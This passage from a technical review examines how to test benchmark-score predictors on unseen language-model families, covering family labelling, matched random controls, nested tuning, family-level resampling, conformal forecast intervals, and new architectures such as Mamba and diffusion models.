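| Maia Polo and colleagues (Sloth) | Size and training tokens | Series, with base and instruct versions separate | None completely | Mean absolute error | Not measured |
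| Zhao and colleagues | First 20% of a training run | Sweep or source | All test sweeps | Skill score | Large for NCPL |
| Guo and colleagues | Seven benchmark-based scores | Provider | One | Mean absolute error | Not measured |

Three of the studies measured no gap, because they tested their predictors only with relatives among the source models or only without them.

The measured family gap tends to shrink as the predictor sees more of the target model's own scores. It tends to grow when researchers remove several families at once, because similar but unrelated families may then also be missing from the training data.

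### Labels that miss relatives

If a family label misses some of the target's relatives, those models stay in the fitting data and the measured gap is too small. A label that is too broad usually makes the measured gap too large, because it also removes models that have little in common with the target.

Each common kind of family label separates some related models. Labels based on names separate a fine-tune from its base model when the fine-tune's name doesn't mention the base. Provider labels separate them when another company made the fine-tune. Base-model labels keep both kinds of fine-tune with their base if the developers disclose it, but they separate generations that one team trained from scratch, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3.

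Distillation trains one model on another model's answers, so two models can be related without sharing weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, started as a Llama model and was then trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. It belongs to both families, so a list with one label per model will leave out one of them.

A safer rule is to remove, for each target, every other model linked to it by developer, base model or teacher. Suppose the developer of the invented Cedar models trained Cedar Mini on answers from Birch 80B. To predict Cedar Mini, researchers would remove all the Birch models and the other Cedar models. To predict Birch 80B, they would remove the other Birch models and Cedar Mini.

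Chains of such links can connect most of the models in a table, so excluding every model connected to the held-out family might leave almost no source models. Researchers could instead exclude only the directly linked models, then repeat the test with a broader rule to see whether the error changes.

### Smaller fitting sets

Removing a large family also leaves the predictor with less data. In the BenchPress table, holding out OpenAI removes 20 of the 84 models, while holding out Mistral removes one. Part of the measured gap for OpenAI could therefore come from the smaller fitting set.

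The effect of losing data on prediction error depends on how much data remains. Ok and colleagues predicted one vision–language benchmark from a model's scores on 13 or 14 others, using between 1 and 128 randomly chosen source models. Across four target benchmarks, the mean absolute error fell from 11–21 points with one source model to 4–10 points with the largest sets. Using more than 64 models barely reduced the error further. On MMT-Bench, for example, it was 3.9 points with either 64 or 128.

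Sparse tables are more sensitive to the number of models used for fitting. When Smola fitted the predictor on a random tenth of the models in MERGED (about 12), R² fell from 0.614 to 0.137. The same reduction made almost no difference on MMLU, where a tenth is still more than 500 models.

A matched random control separates the effect of losing related models from the effect of having less data. To predict GPT-5 without its relatives, researchers remove the 19 other OpenAI models from the BenchPress table. In the control, they keep those 19 and remove 19 random models from other providers, so both versions predict GPT-5 from 64 source models.

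Suppose the error is 4.0 points with the complete table, 4.3 in the control and 5.5 without OpenAI's models. The family gap is then 1.2 points, and the other 0.3 points of the increase come from having less data. The control gives OpenAI's models slightly too much weight, because they make up 30% of its source models but only 23% of those in the complete table.

A stricter control would remove 19 unrelated models whose scores resemble those of the OpenAI models. If removing the OpenAI models still hurt prediction more, shared origin would matter in addition to similarity in scores.

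Bowyer and colleagues kept the number of source models equal in their two tests, but Smola did so only for the release-date splits.

### Pooled and per-family averages

An average over all held-out models mostly describes the largest families. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, tests a detector on 660 measurements from three families. GPT-2 supplies 381 of them (58%), so the study weights the three families' results equally when averaging.

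*CogBattery* (2026) extends this idea to fitting the predictor. It compares 54 models from 23 families on 13 cognitive tasks and predicts each family's scores from those of the other families. It fits the predictor to each family's average scores, so a family with many models counts only once. Every combination of family and task has the same weight in the error.

Weighting families equally estimates how well the predictor will do on a new family, while a pooled average describes its error on a typical model in the table. The equal-weight error is higher than the pooled error if small families are harder to predict, and lower if they are easier. It is also noisier, because a family with one member counts as much as a family with twenty. Researchers also have to use the same average for both errors when they calculate the gap, which Smola's comparison did not do.

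### Settings chosen with the family in view

If a family influenced the choice of the predictor's settings, the error measured on that family is too low, even when the final fit leaves the family out. The family gap is then too small as well.

BenchPress has a mild form of this problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the whole table to choose the number of factors (two), the logit scale and the penalty before removing each provider. The effect is probably small, because several other configurations had median errors within 0.05 points of the one they chose.

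Choosing a benchmark's questions can also leak information. Burkert and colleagues found that sentences chosen to mislead one Grok model also lowered the scores of later Grok models.

Nested validation solves the problem with two loops. The outer loop sets a family aside, and the inner loop chooses the settings using only the remaining families. The researchers then predict the family they set aside. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes such a procedure for predicting economic benchmarks. Each outer round refits everything that depends on the data, including the factors that summarise the benchmarks. The paper also warns that if researchers use held-out errors to pick the best of several regression methods, the error they report for that method will be too low.

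Its loops split individual models, however. In a family test, the inner loop has to hold out families too. Otherwise models from the same family end up on both sides of the inner split, and the researchers may choose a setting that works well only when relatives are present.

### Predicting agents from eight families

The choice of settings had a large effect in the study by Guo and colleagues. They asked how well ordinary benchmarks predict a model's behaviour as an agent, and whether observing that behaviour improves predictions of the model's success. The 15 models served simulated bank customers, called tools and followed the bank's rules in τ²-Bench, an agent benchmark. Each completed 96 or 97 episodes, 1,451 in all.

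A language model rated seven operations in each episode, such as planning, choosing actions and recovering from errors, without seeing the agent's name or its reward. The overall operation score is the average of these ratings. The benchmark profile also has seven scores, for abilities such as reasoning, use of knowledge and following format instructions. These scores come from tests such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

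Each of the eight families contains one provider's models. Three models are GPT, three are Claude, two each are Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek, and one each is GLM, Qwen and MiniMax. Guo and colleagues held out one family at a time and fitted a ridge regression on the rest. The baseline predicts the source models' mean score for every held-out model. The table shows mean absolute errors on a 100-point scale.

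| Prediction | Baseline | Fixed penalty | Nested choice of penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation score from benchmarks | 5.92 | 4.47 | 7.99 |
| Task reward from benchmarks | 8.46 | 6.91 | 7.80 |
| Task reward from operation scores | 8.46 | 4.83 | 4.84 |
| Task reward from both | 8.46 | 4.63 | 6.07 |

With the penalty fixed at 10, all four predictions beat the baseline. But Guo and colleagues chose that value after trying several on all 15 models, so every held-out family influenced the choice. With nested selection, the error for the operation score rises to 7.99, which is worse than predicting the mean.

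The inner loop probably selected a very small penalty in some rounds, which left the regression almost unconstrained when fitting seven weights to 12–14 models. A very large penalty can't explain an error this large, because it pushes predictions towards the mean. Any fixed penalty between 5 and 30 gives an error of 4.47–4.70, so a moderate penalty may also work well on new families, but confirming this would require models that weren't used to choose it.

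Operation scores predict the reward much better than benchmarks do, and nested selection barely changes the result. However, operation scores come from the same episodes as the reward, so obtaining them requires running the agent test.

Guo and colleagues publish the prediction for each model, which allows a breakdown by family. The next table shows this breakdown for the operation score, using the fixed penalty.

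| Family | Models | Baseline error | Predictor's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Claude | 3 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Kimi | 2 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| GLM | 1 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Qwen | 1 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| MiniMax | 1 | 15.4 | 4.5 |
| Equal-weight mean | | 6.4 | 4.7 |

The predictor does worse than the baseline on three of the eight families, and MiniMax M3 alone accounts for half of the predictor's total advantage over it. MiniMax M3 scored 26.8 on the test of task understanding, where no other model scored below 54, so the regression correctly predicted that it would be a weak agent. Measured against the source models' mean, R² falls from 0.37 for all 15 models to 0.13 when MiniMax M3 is left out of the calculation.

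The predicted and actual operation scores have a rank correlation of 0.17, and holding out families may itself lower this figure. Ridge regression starts from the mean of the remaining models, which falls to 62.6 when Guo and colleagues hold out the strong Claude models and rises to 65.3 when they hold out MiniMax. The baseline is therefore lowest for the strongest family and highest for the weakest.

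### Resampling families instead of models

To calculate their intervals, Guo and colleagues drew eight families at random with replacement, kept each family's members together, recalculated the error and repeated this 100,000 times. All three Claude models performed 5.5 to 8.0 points better than predicted, and resampling individual models would have treated these as three independent results.

An analysis of variance on the published errors also gives a rough estimate of about 0.4 for ρ, the within-family correlation of a benchmark predictor's errors. At that value, the 15 models count as about ten independent ones. But only five families have more than one member, and any ρ from 0 to about 0.85 would fit the data.

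Eight families give only 6,435 different resamples, so drawing more can't make up for having few families. For the reward, the intervals support an advantage for using both profiles over benchmarks alone. The advantage is less certain for the operation score. Its predictor beats the baseline by 1.45 points, but the standard error over families is about 0.8, so the difference could be due to chance.

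Guo and colleagues keep the fitted predictions fixed during resampling, which leaves out part of the uncertainty. MiniMax is missing from about a third of the resamples, but the predictions for the other families still come from regressions that included it. Different source families could have produced quite different weights. The fixed predictions also ignore the uncertainty about the penalty, which had a large effect in the nested test.

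Refitting the predictor on every resample would include these sources of variation. *CogBattery* refits its factor analysis on 2,000 resamples of whole families, but keeps its predictions fixed when it calculates intervals for prediction accuracy. If a resample contains two copies of the Claude family, both have to be held out together during refitting, or the predictor will be tested on models it was fitted to.

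Even with perfect intervals, the study couldn't measure a family gap, because it reports no matching test with relatives among the source models.

### A protocol for a family test

1. Decide what the predictor will know about a new model in practice, such as no scores, five benchmark scores or 50 answers. Give it the same information in every version of the test.
2. Record each model's developer, base model and any known teacher. Compare the models' wrong answers to find near-duplicates under different names. Fix the definition of a family before looking at any prediction errors.
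3. For each target, remove all its relatives from every step that learns from data. These steps include standardising scores, filling gaps, choosing questions or benchmarks, and fitting the predictor.
4. Choose the settings in an inner loop that holds out the remaining families one at a time. With fewer than about ten families, compare only a few settings or use a default from earlier work.
5. Run a matched random split. Keep the same target, the same own scores and the same number of source models, but leave the relatives in and remove randomly chosen unrelated models instead. Repeat the draw at least 20 times and choose the settings separately for this version.
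6. If the family contains most of the strongest or largest models, add a control that removes unrelated models of similar strength or size.
7. Compare both versions with a simple baseline. The mean of the source models works for any predictor. If the target has answered a random sample of questions, also use its plain percentage on that sample.
8. Report the error in points for each family, with the number of members and the direction of the misses. Then give the equal-weight mean and the pooled mean, calculated in the same way for both versions.
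9. Calculate the gap for each family, and resample whole families to get an interval for the average gap. Refit the predictor on each resample if the cost allows, keeping copies of a family together. If there are only a few families, show every family's gap next to the interval.

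## What an unseen-family error says about a new architecture

A leave-one-family-out error estimates how well a predictor will do on another family like those already in the table. In most tables, nearly all the families are transformers, so the error may be a poor guide to the predictor's accuracy on a model that has a different architecture or is new in some other way.

### Four ways a model can be new

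| What is new | Example | How well leave-one-family-out imitates it | Closer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A start-up's first transformer | Fairly well | Hold out the family and all later models |
| Architecture | The first diffusion model in the table | Hardly at all, unless no other family has the held-out family's design | Hold out every model with that architecture |
| Training method | The first reasoning models | Poorly, because other families soon adopt the method | Hold out every model trained that way |
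| Capability | A model stronger than all the source models | Only when the family contains the strongest models | Capability extrapolation |

A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. State-space models such as Mamba instead carry forward a fixed-size summary, and hybrid models combine the two. Diffusion language models start from a masked passage and fill it in over several steps, instead of writing one token after another. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, differ in training and can have any of these architectures.

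Even for a new developer's models, holding out a family only imperfectly imitates a real forecast. When Bowyer and colleagues held out Meta's Llama models, the source models could still include Qwen, Google and Granite models, most of which are transformers from the same few years, trained on overlapping web text. The source models could also include models released after the target, which a real forecaster would not have had.

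*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, treats family and time holdouts as separate tests that researchers can combine. It recommends choosing the test that matches how people will use the predictor. A good result on held-out Llama models is some evidence that the predictor will work on a new company's transformer, but much weaker evidence that it will work on a diffusion model.

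### Evidence from Mamba and hybrid models

Few researchers have tested predictors on a new architecture, and no one seems to have published a test of a benchmark predictor fitted on transformers and applied to diffusion language models. The most detailed evidence is about losses, not benchmark scores.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on benchmark tasks. For models with the same training set-up, the relation is close to

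*L*_test = *K* × (*L*_text − *E*_text)^κ + *E*_test.

Here *E*_text and *E*_test are the lowest losses models can reach with the given training data, and *K* and κ are fitted constants. Mayilvahanan and colleagues then changed the training data, the architecture or another setting and checked whether the new models followed the same curve. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing the training data moved the curve substantially, while replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba hardly moved it.

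The table shows average losses on the benchmark tasks after about 8 billion tokens of training. Lower is better.

| Training data | Mamba, 421M parameters | Llama, 417M | Mamba, 368M | Llama, 365M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 | 4.18 | 4.36 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted version) | 4.70 | 4.68 | 4.93 | 5.02 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 | 4.97 | 4.92 |

The two architectures differ by 0.02 to 0.18 when trained on the same data. Models with the same architecture and size differ by 0.56 to 0.87 when one is trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on C4. The family offset may therefore depend more on the training data than on the architecture. A transformer trained on unusual data could be harder to predict than a state-space model trained on familiar data.

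*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises this finding as a rule that models with the same perplexity (another way of expressing loss) have the same capabilities if their training data match. The results above support a weaker version of that rule. The two larger models trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that source, but on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73.

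The models were also small, and the study measured loss on the correct answer, not accuracy. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on the harder ARC-Challenge. A new architecture can also change how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss, which is a further problem for forecasts based on planned training compute.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* comes closest to directly testing predictions of benchmark accuracy on a new architecture, but its unseen families include only one hybrid, OLMo-Hybrid-7B. The other five models are Pythia transformers. The conventional scaling laws' error rises fourfold on these six models, and the Mamba experiments suggest that different training data could account for much of that rise.

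The paper's neural predictor, NeuNeu, accurately predicted the rest of the hybrid's run, although it had been trained only on data from transformers. About 90% of NeuNeu's overall improvement over the logistic law came from using a neural network that takes the run's earlier accuracies as input, and the other 10% came from adding detailed token losses. The result supports using a new model's early scores to predict its later ones, but it doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the hybrid's scores before training began.

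A predictor can also include the architecture as an input. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), adding features of the architecture and training data to model size and token count improved predictions by 16% on GSM8K and 15% on HumanEval, a coding test. The predictor's decision trees can use a feature only if it varies among the source models, so labelling the target "diffusion" cannot improve the forecast if no source model is a diffusion model.

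Vision researchers faced this problem earlier. Many of their accuracy predictors accepted only the family of network designs they were built for. *GENNAPE* (2022) proposed a predictor that accepts any network, trained it on one collection of designs and transferred it to five unseen families, including variants of ResNet and MobileNet. The aim was to rank designs within a family, which doesn't require knowing the family offset.

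### Evidence from reasoning models

Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, offer a natural test of how a new training method affects prediction error. One could fit a predictor on earlier models and compare its errors on reasoning models with its errors on ordinary models of similar strength. No published study appears to have done this.

The nearest evidence comes from *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), which estimates a boundary close to the best score that models reach after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. The boundary stayed about the same over time on most tasks but kept shifting in mathematical reasoning. A compute-based forecast fitted on older models would therefore have gone out of date faster in mathematics than on most other tasks. The paper attributes the shift to algorithmic progress in general,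 so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

Smola's July 2024 cut-off in the Epoch table also falls just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September, but the models after the cut-off include both reasoning models and others. New training methods tend to appear in more capable models, and higher capability alone raised the error of Bowyer and colleagues' best method from about 2 points to 11.

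### From family errors to a forecast interval

A forecaster can use errors on past families to estimate how far off a prediction for a new family might be. This assumes that the families are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their errors is equally likely, so nothing known in advance marks the new family as harder or easier to predict than the others.

If a predictor's errors on eight families are known and its error on a ninth is not, each of the nine errors is equally likely to be the largest. The new error therefore exceeds all eight known errors with a probability of at most 1/9, and stays within the largest of them with a probability of at least 8/9, or 89%. With *F* known families, the latter probability is at least *F*/(*F* + 1), so reaching 95% takes 19 families.

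The table gives invented errors for the first model of each family. The last column shows the predictor's forecast for the new model when that family is left out of the fitting data.

| Family held out | Absolute error (points) | Forecast for the new model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2.4 | 62 |
| Birch | 9.0 | 60 |
| Cedar | 1.2 | 62 |
| Elm | 4.1 | 63 |
| Fir | 1.9 | 62 |
| Hazel | 5.6 | 64 |
| Maple | 2.8 | 61 |
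| Oak | 3.5 | 62 |

Suppose the forecast from all eight families is 62%. The largest error is 9.0 points, so the simple interval runs from 53% to 71%. The second-largest error, 5.6 points, gives a narrower interval of about 56% to 68%, which contains the actual score with a probability of at least 7/9, or about 78%.

These probabilities are exact lower bounds only if the researchers fitted the predictor on other families and used these eight just to measure errors. In leave-one-family-out validation, each error comes from a predictor fitted on seven families, while the forecast comes from one fitted on all eight. If adding or removing one family changes the predictor a lot, the simple interval can be too narrow.

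*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) gives two ways to allow for this. The jackknife+ takes each forecast in the last column and both adds and subtracts the error in the same row. Its interval runs from the lowest result, 60 − 9.0 = 51.0%, to the highest, 64 + 5.6 = 69.6%. The guaranteed probability is only 78%, because the maximum chance of a miss doubles from 1/9 to 2/9. The more cautious jackknife-minmax subtracts the largest error from the lowest forecast and adds it to the highest. That gives 51–73% and restores the 89% guarantee, although such intervals are usually wider than necessary.

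### Families with several members

Conformal prediction methods build intervals from past errors without assuming a particular distribution. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) extended them to observations from a new group. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) developed hierarchical conformal prediction, which gives every group the same total weight, however many members it has.

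With eight families, each has a weight of 1/9, shared equally among its members. The remaining 1/9 represents the new family, whose error is treated as infinite. The forecaster adds up the weights, starting from the smallest error, until the total reaches the desired probability.

Suppose Birch has three models, with errors of 3.0, 7.0 and 9.0 points, and each other family still has one model. The weights of all the errors up to 5.6 points add up to 7/9 + 1/27, or 81%, so an 80% interval extends 5.6 points either side of the forecast. If the 9.0-point error were Birch's only one, those weights would add up to 78%, short of 80%, and the interval would have to extend to 9.0 points.

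The weight on an infinite error makes intervals wide when there are few families. With eight families, an 80% interval has to include 90% of the weighted past errors. A 95% interval would have to include more than 100% of them, so the method returns an infinite interval, which for a benchmark means 0–100%. In one of Lee and colleagues' simulations, with 20 groups of two observations and a target of 80%, the intervals contained the true value 85.5% of the time. A similar method without the infinite error had narrower intervals, but they contained the true value only 76.6% of the time.

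Hierarchical exchangeability also requires the members of a family to be interchangeable. Model families often violate this because later members tend to be stronger. Someone forecasting benchmark scores for a developer's first model should therefore use errors on other developers' first models, as in the eight-family example.

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) gives a guarantee that covers most members of a new group, such as a model family, rather than a single member. As in leave-one-family-out validation, the method fits a predictor without each group in turn. It then finds an error that few members of the left-out group exceed, and uses these errors to build jackknife-minmax intervals. The intervals can be set to cover, for example, at least 90% of a new group's members with 80% probability.

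Like resampling whole families, all these methods treat the family as the unit. Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead calibrate one set of 80% BenchPress intervals on errors from other benchmarks. This shows how errors vary between benchmarks but doesn't test the intervals on a new family.

### Why a new architecture breaks the assumption

If all eight past families are transformers and the ninth is a diffusion model, the forecaster knows beforehand that the ninth is different. The forecaster then has no reason to think each of the nine errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the 89% guarantee no longer holds.

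Suppose prediction errors on transformer families follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4.5 points. An interval of 9 points either side of the prediction would contain the true score for about 95% of new transformer families. If a new architecture shifts all the errors by 6 points, the same interval would contain the true score only about 75% of the time.

*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) gives a formula for the possible loss. It covers a method in which each past error comes from a predictor fitted only on earlier data, much like a release-date test. If the data points are independent, the interval contains the new value with a probability of at least

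1 − 2α − 2*D*,

where α is the chosen error rate and *D* is the average distance between the past distributions and the new one. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With α at 0.05, the guarantee falls from 90% to 70% if *D* is 0.1, and disappears if *D* is 0.45. These are worst cases, and the actual coverage could be much better.

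Nobody can calculate *D* for an architecture with no results. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that no method can guarantee coverage for an arbitrary new distribution, and that estimating this distance is impractical without knowing the distributions. A forecaster can widen the interval by judgement, but can't calculate the probability that the wider interval will contain the result.

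*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives recent data more weight, which keeps the loss of coverage small if the distribution drifts slowly. If the distribution changes suddenly, the method needs plenty of data from after the change. Successive generations of transformers may resemble a slow drift, but the first diffusion model in a table would be a sudden change with no later data.

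### Too lenient for some forecasts, too strict for others

Leave-one-family-out validation probably underestimates the error on a new architecture, because the source models nearly always include other families with the held-out family's design, training methods and level of capability. The Mamba results are the main evidence against this, since they suggest that architecture may add little error when the training data are familiar. But those results come from small models with conventional training, and a forecaster rarely knows what data a new developer used.

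Leave-one-family-out validation is too strict for a new model in a known series, such as the next Qwen model, because it removes older models in the series that a forecaster would have data on. A release-date split that keeps those models gives a more realistic error estimate.

Scores from known members of the same family can also narrow the interval. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Lee and colleagues to a group with a few known members. Suppose two Cedar models already have scores. The method keeps families with more than two members, picks one of those families at random and treats Cedar as if it will grow to that family's size. It then uses one known Cedar model to adjust the prediction and the other to help set the interval's width, and does the same in the comparison families. The guarantee still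 requires members of a family to be interchangeable, so it may fail for a successor that is much stronger than its predecessors.

A release-date split is also a better guide when a forecaster expects a mixture of new families and successors, as someone maintaining a leaderboard would. *DISCO* (2025) chooses the questions on which source models disagree most and predicts a model's full score from its answers to them. On MMLU, with source models drawn from 385 older models and targets from 40 newer ones, its mean absolute error was 1.25 points, compared with 2.85 for using the percentage correct on random questions. The DISCO error is averaged over five resampled versions of one split, so it describes a single period. BenchPress, which predicts from scores on other benchmarks, had a median error of about 5 points on new releases when given five of each model's scores.

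Once a model with a new architecture exists, testing it on a small random sample of questions is often better than predicting its score from past families. For a model that scores 62% on a large benchmark, about 75 random questions give an 89% interval of 9 points either side, as wide as the simple interval from the eight families. With 300 questions, the interval shrinks to about 4.5 points either side. These sampling intervals hold for any architecture because they depend only on choosing the questions at random.

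A forecaster has no such answers before training, but a developer can train a small model with the new architecture on the planned data and use its scores to estimate the family offset. The small model has to score clearly above chance, or it could distort the forecast, as Pythia's smallest model probably did in Sloth.
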